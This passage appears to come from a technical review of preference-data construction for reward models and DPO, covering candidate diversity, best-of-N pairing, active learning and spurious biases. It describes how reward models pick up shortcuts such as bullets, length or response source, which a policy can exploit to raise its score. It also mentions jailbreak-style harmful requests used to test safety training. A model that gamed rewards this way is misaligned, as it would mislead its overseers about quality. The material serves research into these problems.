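On the groups, they point out that a two-dimensional plot of their new data retains only 25% to 41% of the variance. They also had a language model label what each response compares time to. In the original data, 90.2% of responses compare it to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. The data therefore contain one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, which makes it a favorable example for the original claim.

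This correction doesn't make independent samples more useful as candidates. If 90.2% of responses use a river, there is a 66% chance that four random draws all do. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration. They tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a single model's responses to one prompt still had an average similarity of 0.805, so the problem persisted in newer models on these prompts.

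Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is stronger. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for responses to unrelated prompts, which have a median of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score higher than that because they share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. When a language model identified the ideas, the median was 0.70 and 20% of these pairs scored above 0.8. When a clustering program identified them, the median was 0.72 and 32% scored above 0.8.

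The 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues found is still two to three times as high, so some excess similarity remains. Without a matched set of human responses, neither group can show whether models are more repetitive than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had generated most of the submissions. The lack of human data matters less for choosing candidates than for claims about human creativity, because judges need alternatives to compare even if people would have written the same river metaphor.

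Given the baseline result, a developer who removes near-duplicates by discarding one response from every pair with a similarity above 0.8 would split many pairs whose responses express different ideas. Reading a sample of pairs near the threshold, or having a language model compare the ideas in them, would show how often this happens.

Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper by Jiang and colleagues as concluding that solutions are needed "at the model training level". They reply that the failure of min-p says little about other methods, especially since their earlier reanalysis of human ratings found no evidence that min-p increases diversity. In a more cautious version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues describe decoding methods as an important part of the solution and training as another. They also say that the unrelated prompts are only a reference for the similarity scale, so the two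 groups are closer on these points than the quotations suggest.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to consider what most models would write and choose something else. Each rewording usually increased the spread of the embeddings. With the poet prompt, one measure of how many dimensions the responses occupy rose from 13.8 to 44.8.

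The gain in ideas was much smaller. The effective number of ideas, which is the exponential of the entropy used in the pilot, rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, which could be chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeling model could classify, but the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality either, so the experiment shows that prompts can change the similarity scores but not that they produce better candidates.

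Responses to these reworded prompts were still sampled independently. Some of the new data suggest that asking for several ideas at once might work better. With the ordinary prompt, 132 of the 750 responses about time offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons the labeling model found occurred only in those responses. The models could produce these alternatives but rarely did when they gave a single metaphor.

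### Other ways to prompt for differences

*Intent Factored Generation*, which samples a short plan at a high temperature before writing the response at a lower one, gives the developer more control over what varies. If i is the plan, a response has the probability

π(y | x) = Σᵢ p(i | x) × p(y | x, i)

The higher temperature applies only to p(i | x). A developer can get a model to write plans by putting a few examples in the prompt, or by fine-tuning it on responses that another model has annotated with keywords. For mathematics, the method adds a plan before each reasoning step. The paper reports that, given several attempts per problem, the model solves more mathematics and coding problems this way than with ordinary sampling.

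The plans are still drawn independently, so two can be the same. Because plans are short, a developer could generate 20, remove the duplicates and generate full responses only for the rest. Judges shouldn't see the plans. An odd keyword in a plan can also pull a response off topic. For code, the plans are written as comments, one for every one to three lines. Unless the developer removes these comments, the candidates will have more comments than the policy's usual code, and the reward model may learn to score the comments.

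Verbalized sampling, which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, prompts the model for several responses and a probability for each. It is a form of joint sampling, and it also lets a developer request unlikely responses. Schaeffer and colleagues cite it among the evidence that prompts can increase diversity. The model generates these probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would produce each response in ordinary sampling. A developer would need to check them before using them as sampling weights. The list format may also make responses shorter than the policy's usual ones.

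When a dataset lacks a particular fault, the developer can prompt a model to produce it. In RMBoost (2024), Jiaming Shen and colleagues generate one response and then prompt for a second that is better or worse in specified respects, such as relevance or completeness. This produces a preference label and gives some control over the gap between the two responses. But because the second response depends on the first, it may read like an edited copy. The requested fault can also be too obvious, or it can be missing, in which case the label is wrong.

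*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), by Tianlu Wang and colleagues at Meta, describes a method for training model judges that creates the fault indirectly. A model rewrites the user's request as a similar but different one and answers the new version, and that answer becomes the rejected response to the original request. If the original asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, the altered request might ask about a soft yolk. "About six minutes" is fluent and correct for the altered request but wrong for the original, which makes it a harder test than a deliberately clumsy answer.

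The method mostly teaches a judge to notice when an answer doesn't fit the request. It teaches the judge little about tone, or about which of two relevant answers is better. Some altered requests will be so close to the original that the "rejected" answer is equally good. Before training on prompted faults of either kind, a team can have people judge a few hundred pairs without seeing the intended labels, then drop any type of fault where their judgments often differ from those labels. Adding ordinary pairs from the policy, in which both responses come from the same prompt, gives the reward model examples it can't get right by recognizing the instruction behind a response.

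## How many candidates to draw and which pairs to judge

A developer has to decide how many candidates to draw for each prompt and which of them to compare. Sixteen candidates make 120 possible pairs, far more than most labeling budgets allow. A common shortcut is best-of-N sampling, in which the developer draws N candidates, has a judge pick the best as the chosen response, and pairs it with one rejected response.

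### Pairs built from the best of N

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze two ways to pick the rejected response:

- **Best against random** takes it at random from the other N − 1 candidates. Frick and colleagues built their pairs this way from 16 responses.
- **Best against worst** takes the candidate the judge likes least. Li and Khashabi did this with sets of four.

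At N = 2, both methods compare the two candidates. With the four egg-boiling answers, the first method would pair A with B, C or D, and the second would always pair A with D. Neither would compare B with C, the only pair the reward model in that example ranked in the wrong order.

To work out what a reward model learns from such pairs, Pukdee and colleagues start with a simplified version, in which the developer draws the rejected response separately from the same distribution as the candidates. Let F(y) be the fraction of that distribution that is no better than response y. A response wins a set of N only if it beats the other N − 1, which has a probability of about F(y)^(N−1). It therefore turns up as the chosen response about N × F(y)^(N−1) times as often as it turns up as the rejected one. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model makes the reward equal to the logarithm of this ratio, up to a constant,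 and the margin is

r(y) − r(y′) = N log(F(y) / F(y′)) + a remainder that stays bounded as N grows

For two responses with F(y) = 0.9 and F(y′) = 0.5, the leading term is 1.2 at N = 2 and 4.7 at N = 8. If each response has a low probability, as is typical of long texts, the remainder is −log(F(y)/F(y′)), or about −0.6, so the full margins are 0.6 and 4.1.

The learned reward keeps the judge's ranking, but the size of a margin depends on rank and on the number of candidates, N, instead of on how strongly judges prefer one response. Datasets built with different values of N imply different margins for the same two responses, so a reward model trained on a mixture learns a compromise between them.

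In practice, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same set, so an accurate judge always picks the better of the two. The loss then keeps falling as the margins grow, and no finite reward is optimal. For reward models with bounded outputs, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned margins approach those of the simplified versions as N increases. The average squared difference between them is at most a constant divided by N − 1 when the best response is paired with a random one, and it shrinks exponentially when the best is paired with the worst.

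### The comparisons that disappear

Wider margins make the ranking easier to learn, but a larger N also removes comparisons from the data. In the simplified version, both responses in a pair fall below the median only if all N candidates and the separate rejected response do, which happens with probability 0.5^(N+1). For the two practical methods, the last two columns of the table give the share of pairs with both responses above the median.

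| N | Leading term of the margin (F = 0.9 and 0.5) | Both below median, separate rejected response | Both above median, best against random | Both above median, best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.1% | 35% | 6% |
| 8 | 4.7 | 0.2% | 43% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 9.4 | 0.0008% | 47% | 0.002% |

Pairing the best response with a random one gives some comparisons between two good responses but none between two poor ones. Pairing the best with the worst gives neither. Since RL needs a reward model that can rank good responses against each other, this is a reason to choose the rejected response at random when N is large and the judge is accurate.

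Connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the responses that matter, tends to fall as well. With a separate rejected response, the comparison graph approaches a star, where the best response is linked to every other response and the others aren't linked to each other. With best against worst, it approaches a single link between the two extremes. Pukdee and colleagues prove bounds that allow connectivity to shrink exponentially with N but don't show that it must, because the upper bound contains a term that doesn't shrink. Measured connectivity did fall with N in both their synthetic and real data.

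They combine the two effects in a bound on accuracy, where the error term is proportional to

C(n) / (N² λ)

Here λ is the connectivity, and C(n) shrinks as the number of pairs n grows. In this bound, a larger N reduces the error term only if λ falls more slowly than 1/N². When n is large, the error term is already small, so a larger N can reduce it only slightly. The bound also treats the largest margin the reward model can represent as a constant, although the margins it has to represent grow with N. In the example above, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.23 at a margin of 0.6 to 0.016 at a margin of 4.1, which cancels some of the benefit of wide margins.

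Pukdee and colleagues tested this trade-off in a synthetic experiment that reused the 16 random vectors from their earlier study, with the simplified pairs and a uniform distribution for both training and testing. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 matched or beat every larger value, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

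For a more realistic test, they generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the judge. They then trained a linear reward model on frozen embeddings. Larger N again helped when pairs were few. With 2,048 pairs at N = 16, the reward model was as accurate as with 8,192 pairs at N = 2, although the larger N required twice as many generated responses. Pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when pairs were few, and about equally well when there were many.

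The crossover didn't appear in this experiment, as small values of N caught up as the number of pairs grew but never took the lead. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs don't cover all responses evenly. The same judge also labeled both the training and test pairs, so the training labels contained no errors by the test's standard, whereas human judges picking from 16 responses would make some.

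### Counting the judgments

From these results, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. The advice to use a large N when labels are scarce depends on how many comparisons it takes to find the best response. In a knockout tournament, each comparison eliminates one candidate, so finding the best of N takes N − 1 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues say a simple tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. With 16 candidates, there are four rounds and 15 comparisons.

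| | N = 2 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Responses generated | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Judgments at log₂ N per pair | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Judgments needed to find the best | 8,192 | 30,720 |
| Judgments needed to find the best and the worst | 8,192 | 45,056 |

By the correct count, the N = 16 dataset takes 3.75 times as much effort to label as the N = 2 dataset, although the log₂ N count makes them equal. The effort needed for the N = 16 dataset would label 30,720 pairs at N = 2. A large N therefore wouldn't save labels in this experiment if judges could only compare two responses at a time.

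Drawing more candidates could still save effort if judges looked at them all together. Since N = 16 needs a quarter as many pairs as N = 2, it saves time if picking the best of 16 takes less than four times as long as picking the better of two. This seems plausible for images, which Pukdee and colleagues mention. It is unlikely for long answers, because a judge would have to read eight times as much text for each pick.

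A knockout can also eliminate the best response. If that response wins each match with probability 0.9, it survives four rounds only 66% of the time. The winner will usually still be a good response, but the dataset will differ slightly from the one the theory describes.

Developers who run a knockout with human judges should keep all 15 comparisons, which connect all 16 responses because each eliminated response is linked to the one that beat it. Pairing the winner with a randomly chosen response instead leaves only one pair, which the judges may never have compared directly. As with full rankings, developers should process all the pairs from one prompt together to avoid overfitting.

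### Letting a preference model pick the pair

The number of comparisons matters much less if a model makes them. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a base preference model on half of a human-labeled dataset. For each prompt in the other half, they drew 64 responses from the SFT policy at a temperature of 0.7 and ran a tournament with the base model as the judge. Winners played winners and losers played losers until one best and one worst response remained, which takes 94 comparisons. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mix of human-labeled pairs and these best-and-worst pairs.

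The results below are for a dataset of Reddit post summaries and an 11-billion-parameter model. For the last column, each reward model picked the best of 64 new summaries, and a separately trained preference model compared that summary with an ordinary one from the policy.

| Training data | Accuracy on human preferences | Win rate of the selected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
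| Plus pairs from two candidates | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With two candidates, the base model labeled every pair, including the close ones, and its mistakes slightly lowered accuracy. With 64 candidates, it labeled only the pair it rated highest and lowest, so the two responses were far apart in its ratings. When Pace and colleagues checked the labels with GPT-4, accuracy rose with the number of candidates and eventually exceeded that of high-confidence human labels.

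Pairing the best response with the worst clearly beat pairing it with a random one here, whereas the two were about equal with many pairs in the UltraFeedback experiment. The judges may explain the difference. Skywork-Reward-V2's judgments were correct by definition in that experiment, but the base model here agreed with people only 72.5% of the time, so the wide gap between best and worst may have kept some of its errors out of the data. A developer with a weak judge therefore has more reason to pair best with worst, despite the narrower range of comparisons.

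Pace and colleagues also prove that if the base model's preference probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, the selected pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. The proof assumes that some pair of responses exists for which the true preference is certain. More importantly, ε is the largest error on any pair, and a search through many candidates tends to find the ones the base model overrates. A model that is usually accurate but greatly overrates responses containing one odd phrase has a large ε. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this problem up to N = 64, but a developer using a larger N would need to check again.

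The added pairs reportedly helped about as much as doubling the human data, or more. One reason may be that people had labeled summaries the policy was unlikely to write, while the 64 candidates came from the policy itself. The experiment changed the source of the responses and also selected the extremes, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Putting candidates between the responses that matter

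A developer can change two things in the margin formula, N and the candidate distribution, which determines F. Pukdee and colleagues define the between mass of two responses as F(y) − F(y′), the share of the distribution that lies between them in quality. More mass between two responses widens their margin. Raising N widens every margin, while changing the distribution can widen the margins that matter for a particular use.

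The location of the mass also matters, because the margin depends on the ratio of the two values of F. With a randomly chosen rejected response, a tenth of the distribution between F = 0.1 and F = 0.2 adds about 0.69 × N to the margin, while the same mass between 0.8 and 0.9 adds only 0.12 × N. With best against worst, the formula is symmetric, so either position adds 0.81 × N. A developer who wants wide margins between good and very good responses therefore gets less from the mass between them with random rejected responses than with best against worst.

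Pukdee and colleagues derive separate advice for three uses. For safety, candidates should include many mediocre responses, because these lie between harmful and acceptable ones. For reasoning, many candidates should be nearly correct. For general use, they should cover the middle and upper parts of the quality range.

To test this, they varied how often candidates from a given score band appeared. Each band covered 30% of a prompt's responses and was centered at the 15th, 30th, 50th, 70th or 85th percentile. Their acceptance rule raised a band's share from 30% to 68% or lowered it to 8%. For each setting, they built 512 best-against-random pairs with N = 4 and averaged the accuracy over 10 runs.

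| Use and dataset | Raised accuracy | Lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More responses around the 15th percentile | More around the 85th, or fewer low-scoring ones |
| Reasoning (GSM8K) | Fewer around the 50th | More around the 85th |
| General (UltraFeedback) | Fewer in the middle and upper range | More around the 30th, 50th or 85th |

The safety results fit the advice best. Adding low-scoring responses helped, and replacing them with high-scoring ones did substantial harm. But the advice was to add mediocre responses, not the worst ones, so the results match it only if this generator's worst responses are mostly flawed rather than dangerous. That is plausible for a model that has had safety training.

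In the reasoning results, removing responses from the middle of the range gave the best accuracy, although someone following the advice might have added them. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the generator was already strong. Its responses scored around 25, about the same as the chosen responses in the test, while the rejected ones averaged around 15. The plausible wrong answers were therefore near the bottom of the generator's range, and removing the middle increased their share. But it also increased the share of the top 35% of responses, which became 46% of those that remained, and adding responses near the top lowered accuracy in the other setting.

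The GSM8K test also can't be used to tell whether the new reward model would catch wrong answers that Skywork-Reward-V2 prefers, because those cases were removed. Each test pair combined a correct solution with the incorrect one that Skywork-Reward-V2 scored highest, and Pukdee and colleagues kept only pairs in which the correct solution still scored at least 2 points higher.

For general use, they interpret adding responses to a band as concentrating the distribution and removing them as spreading it out. The results agree with the advice under that interpretation, but cutting one band to 8% also leaves a gap in the range the advice says to cover. They call the evidence from the score distributions weaker, since the worst setting was only slightly more peaked than the best.

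A stricter test would be to calculate the between mass of the test pairs under each setting, predict how the settings will rank, and only then train the reward models. Until someone does this, between mass is safer to use for diagnosing a dataset than for designing one. For example, if a reward model confuses acceptable and harmful responses, the developer can score a sample of candidates and count how many fall between the two. If there are hardly any, a weaker checkpoint is one way to supply them.

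### Selecting from a large pool

When many models write candidates, even a single prompt can have thousands of possible pairs. To build a Chinese preference dataset with their method, *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had 65 models, ranging from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters, answer each prompt, which gives 2,080 pairs. To reduce the number, they computed an embedding of each response and used K-means to group the embeddings into five clusters. They kept the response nearest each cluster's center, which leaves 10 pairs per prompt. In the cluster that contained GPT-4's response, they kept that response instead, so that every set included at least one good answer.

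Clustering removes near-copies before anyone pays to judge them. It also discards unusual responses, because it keeps only the one nearest each cluster's center, which is the most typical. Embeddings capture length, format and topic as well as quality, so five clusters could yield five equally good answers with different layouts.

Because GPT-4's response is always kept, a reward model could learn to favor GPT-4's responses by recognizing their source instead of judging their quality. GPT-4 appears in 4 of the 10 pairs for every prompt, whereas five responses picked at random from the 65 would include it for 8% of prompts. GPT-4 also judged the pairs in the final dataset, so it was often comparing its own response with another model's. Jin and colleagues report that models trained on their data outperformed models trained on other open datasets, one of them 180 times larger. The datasets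 also differ in prompts, response models and judges, so the comparison doesn't show how much clustering contributed.

Active learning uses the labels collected so far to decide which pair to judge next. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested it with Gemini Nano, a small model from Google, which generated 100 responses to each prompt. An algorithm selected two of them, and a simulated judge picked the better one. To measure uncertainty, they trained ten small reward models on the same embeddings and looked at how much their scores differed. They compared four ways of selecting the pair:

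- **Passive sampling** takes two responses at random.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favors responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- **Infomax** takes the pair on which the ten models disagree most about the winner.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks one of the ten models at random and takes its favorite response, then repeats this until a model with a different favorite comes up.

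If one model scores response 17 highest and another scores response 62 highest, double Thompson sampling compares those two. Either could be the best of the 100, so the label helps identify the best one. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling gave the best results. It needed only about 3,000 queries to reach the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000.

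The saving would probably be smaller in other settings. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained each reward model from a buffer that held only the latest 3,200 pairs. After about 3,000 queries, the buffer still held all the pairs from double Thompson sampling, but after 30,000 it had dropped almost nine-tenths of those from passive sampling. A developer would normally train on all 30,000 pairs. The evaluation also had the reward model pick the best of 100 responses from the same generator, which is what double Thompson sampling is designed to learn. The method generates more text as well, since 3,000 queries with 100 candidates each take 300,000 responses, while 30,000 passive pairs take 60,000.

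Still, the judge makes only one comparison per prompt, which avoids the extra comparisons a human-judged knockout would need. *West-of-N* uses a model both to select the pair and to label it. Here the model only selects the pair, and an independent label can correct its mistakes.

When a developer hires annotators, the second response can be one that is unlikely to win, because a poor response does no harm to a user. For this case, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) suggests choosing the second response whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome under the current reward model. But such pairs can be hard to judge, because people may struggle to answer queries selected only for how informative they are (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). A developer can measure this difficulty by comparing how long judges take and how often they agree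 on the selected pairs and on random ones.

Another way to choose pairs is D-optimal design, a method from statistics. It selects the pairs that maximize the determinant of the total information matrix, which is the sum of the p(1 − p)δδᵀ matrices from the information formula. This shrinks the overall range of plausible reward weights. Uncertainty sampling instead picks the pair with the smallest estimated margin. Zhao and Jun's method, described earlier, combines the two by weighing the uncertainty about a pair's margin against the margin's estimated size.

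Zhao and Jun tested their method on HH-RLHF with a linear reward model on frozen embeddings, selecting 50 pairs at a time and averaging over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. Their method was more accurate than both throughout. They also had the trained reward models choose among eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and used two larger reward models to judge the choices. By this measure, their method beat all five alternatives at three labeling budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

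Uncertainty sampling can also perform badly. In a synthetic test, Zhao and Jun built 60 easy pairs, plus 40 near-ties that all depended on the same trait. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the near-ties, so the model learned too little about the other traits to predict many of the easy pairs with confidence.

A developer with a labeled dataset may want to keep only part of it. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs that are hardest for an existing model. They use a DPO-trained model and its reference model to compute the DPO reward of each response. They then rank the pairs by the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, and keep the 10% with the smallest gaps. In tests on four datasets, covering both reward models and DPO, they report that this beat training on the full dataset in over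 67.5% of cases. The best share to keep was between 10% and 15%.

Qi and colleagues' preference for pairs with the smallest gaps appears to contradict Lin and colleagues, who got better reward models by keeping the pairs with the widest gaps, and Wang and colleagues, whose lowest-ranked pairs mostly had the wrong label. The conflict is greater because Qi and colleagues rank by the signed gap, not its absolute size, so pairs in which the existing model prefers the rejected response come first. They justify the method by showing that small gaps produce large gradients, but wrong labels also produce large gradients.

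The type of gap may explain some of the difference. Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used reward models trained on the pairs they were sorting, so a small or negative gap meant that the model had failed to fit a pair even after seeing its label. Qi and colleagues' DPO model need not have been trained on the pairs it sorts, so a small gap may mean only that the model hasn't learned the preference yet. Label quality probably matters too. Three of Qi and colleagues' four datasets are synthetic, while both earlier studies used human labels from HH-RLHF.

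Before training on the pairs with the smallest gaps, a developer can have a second judge relabel a few hundred of them without seeing the original labels. If the two judges disagree on about half the pairs, most of the pairs are near-ties. If the second judge usually prefers the response that was originally rejected, most of the selected pairs were mislabeled.

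## How a poor candidate set biases the reward model

A reward model can become biased even when every label is right, because it learns from anything that differs between chosen and rejected responses, including traits the judges ignored. Relabeling a sample of pairs can reveal wrong labels, but not this bias.

### The log-ratio theorem

Pukdee and colleagues prove a precise version of this. Suppose that, for a prompt x, a developer draws the chosen response from a distribution p₊ and, independently, the rejected response from a distribution p₋. For any two responses y and y′, the probability that the dataset contains the pair with y chosen is proportional to p₊(y | x) × p₋(y′ | x), and the probability that it contains the pair with y′ chosen is proportional to p₊(y′ | x) × p₋(y | x). The ratio of the first probability to the second gives the odds that y is the chosen response.

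In the Bradley–Terry model, the same odds are e raised to the margin r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)) − log(p₊(y′ | x) / p₋(y′ | x))

Up to a constant for each prompt, the learned reward is therefore

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

The formula depends on how often a response appears among the chosen and the rejected responses, but not on why. If an opening phrase is four times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, and is unrelated to everything else in them, it adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the reward.

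If a developer labels responses by their source, with a strong model writing every chosen response and a weak model writing every rejected one, the independence condition holds exactly. The reward is then log(p_strong / p_weak), which is the best possible score for guessing which model wrote a response. More data of the same kind only brings the reward model closer to that score.

The condition usually fails when judges compare the responses, because their choice depends on both responses. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model can represent their true reward, training recovers that reward. Real reward models fall somewhere in between. They can't infer quality perfectly from the text, so they also use other traits that help predict the label.

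### The source shortcut

Suppose a strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and a weak model in 20%, and bullets have no effect on quality. In mixed pairs, with one response from each model, only the strong model's response has bullets in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), and only the weak model's does in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). In the other 32%, both responses have bullets or neither does.

If the strong model always wins, the bulleted response is chosen in 64 of every 68 pairs that differ in bullets, or 94%. If the strong model wins 92% of the time, as in the two-checkpoint example, the figure is (64 × 0.92 + 4 × 0.08) / 68, or 87%. At that rate, a reward model whose only input was whether a response had bullets would score bulleted responses 1.91 higher.

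A real reward model takes the whole text as input, so the size of the bias depends on how accurately it measures quality. Suppose the same two checkpoints produce responses with average quality 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model estimates the quality of each response with an error whose standard deviation is also 1. If its estimates for two responses are equal but only one has bullets, the odds are 16 to 1 that the bulleted one came from the stronger checkpoint. The probability that the bulleted response is better is 80%, which corresponds to a reward margin of about 1.4. If the reward model measured quality without error, it would give bullets no weight.

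In mixed pairs, bullets do indicate which response is better. But in RL every response comes from the policy, so they no longer do, and the policy can raise its score just by adding bullets.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a synthetic test with a similar structure. Each response has a hidden quality, some noisy features that reflect it, and some spurious features. The labels depend only on the quality. One setting controls how strongly the spurious features correlate with quality. Another links their noise to the noise in the real features, so a reward model can use a spurious feature to cancel part of that noise. The spurious feature can therefore gain weight even if it doesn't correlate with quality.

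Pairs from a single model reduce the bias. In 32% of these pairs, only one response has bullets, and that response wins half the time. The table shows the effect of combining these pairs with mixed ones when the strong model wins 92% of the mixed pairs.

| Share of mixed pairs | Bulleted response chosen, when only one has bullets | Margin a bullets-only model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 1.91 |
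| 67% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 65% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.29 |

The 67% row comes from drawing two responses from each model and ranking all four. Even the smallest margin in the table, 0.29, can matter after RL. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using bullets by e^(0.29/0.1), or about 18. A policy that started with bullets in 80% of its responses would end with them in nearly 99%.

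Removing all the mixed pairs would eliminate this bias, but then no comparison would link the two models' scores. Even a few mixed pairs put the scores on one scale, so a developer can keep a minority of mixed pairs, or keep more and give each less weight in the loss.

### Evidence from safety training

The closest experiment tested DPO instead of a separate reward model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, fine-tuned six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the chosen and rejected responses came from. They then tried 100 harmful requests designed to get past each model's safety training. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5, and a rating of 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the averages over the six models:

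| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | The model's own | 56.5% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 53.8% |
| Best of a pool from 6 similar-sized models | Worst of the same pool | 28.3% |
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | Human-rejected response from the dataset | 25.7% |
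| Best of a pool from 11 models | Worst of the same pool | 22.2% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14.3% |

The three worst recipes all took the chosen responses from one source and the rejected responses from another. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, a linear classifier separated them from the rejected ones with almost no overlap, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. When all the responses came from the model itself, the two groups overlapped more and the loss fell slowly.

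Using outside responses was not enough to cause the failure. The human-labeled pairs contained none of the trained model's own text, yet they led to fewer than half as many successful attacks as the GPT-4o pairs. In all of the worst recipes, a response's source was enough to tell its label.

The labels may also have contributed, because nobody compared the two responses in those three recipes. If the model had already refused a harmful request, its refusal was still labeled as rejected. By the log-ratio theorem, a refusal earns a reward only if the outside source refuses more often than the model does. Some of these pairs may have taught the model nothing about safety, even without a shortcut based on style.

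Wang and colleagues tried to find which trait was responsible in the pairs with human-preferred chosen responses. For one model, 51% of attacks succeeded before any correction, 49% after they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched the responses' relevance to the prompt. With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero. Many less obvious differences between the sources may remain after these corrections.

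The advantage of using only the model's own responses is less certain, because a cruder, keyword-based measure gave that recipe an average attack success rate of 54%, compared with 36% for the pool of 11 models. The GPT-4o pairs again did badly, at 77%. General benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with general prompts, each model's average score on five benchmarks varied by no more than 2 points between recipes.

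*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a smaller but statistically significant effect in reward models. When scoring the same responses, reward models based on Tülu scored Tülu's responses higher, relative to other models' responses, than reward models based on Llama or Qwen did, and the same pattern held for the other two families. Reward models trained on Tülu's preference data also gave Tülu's responses higher relative scores than reward models trained on another dataset did. A developer who starts the reward model from the policy's own family may therefore bias it toward that family before collecting any labels.

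### Length and format

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so judges have a good reason to prefer some of them. The bias arises when the reward model scores answers higher for length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this affected RL with 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, with human comparisons of long answers; Stack, with technical answers ranked by votes; and RLCD, with synthetic conversations.

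One study sorted responses from before and after RL by length into 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each range. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the ranges, so only 2% of the gain was independent of length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" replaced the learned reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a chosen length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the policy trained with this formula to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the learned reward model. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

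The simulated judges may also have favored length, but a preference for length can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight SFT responses to each WebGPT prompt averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the SFT model pushed this policy toward more descriptive answers instead of repetition.

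These were small models from 2023, but the attempts to remove the bias are still useful. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs so that the chosen response was shorter as often as it was longer, in steps of 10 tokens. The table shows how this changed the reward model's accuracy and the correlation between reward and length.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
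|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did little better than guessing. The slightly negative correlations suggest that balancing can overcorrect. If longer answers are often better, making them win only half the time gives extra weight to cases where the shorter answer won. The reward model then learns to favor the shorter of two equally good answers.

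Balancing hardly changed the correlation on RLCD. In that dataset, the chosen responses came from one prompt and the rejected responses from another that asked for unhelpful output, so the two sets had different distributions, as in the log-ratio theorem. The reward model may have learned other signs of the helpful prompt that are also more common in longer responses.

Adding augmented data to the reward model's training worked better. On WebGPT, it halved the correlation to 0.35 and raised accuracy slightly, to 62.5%. It also lowered the correlation on the other two datasets without reducing accuracy.

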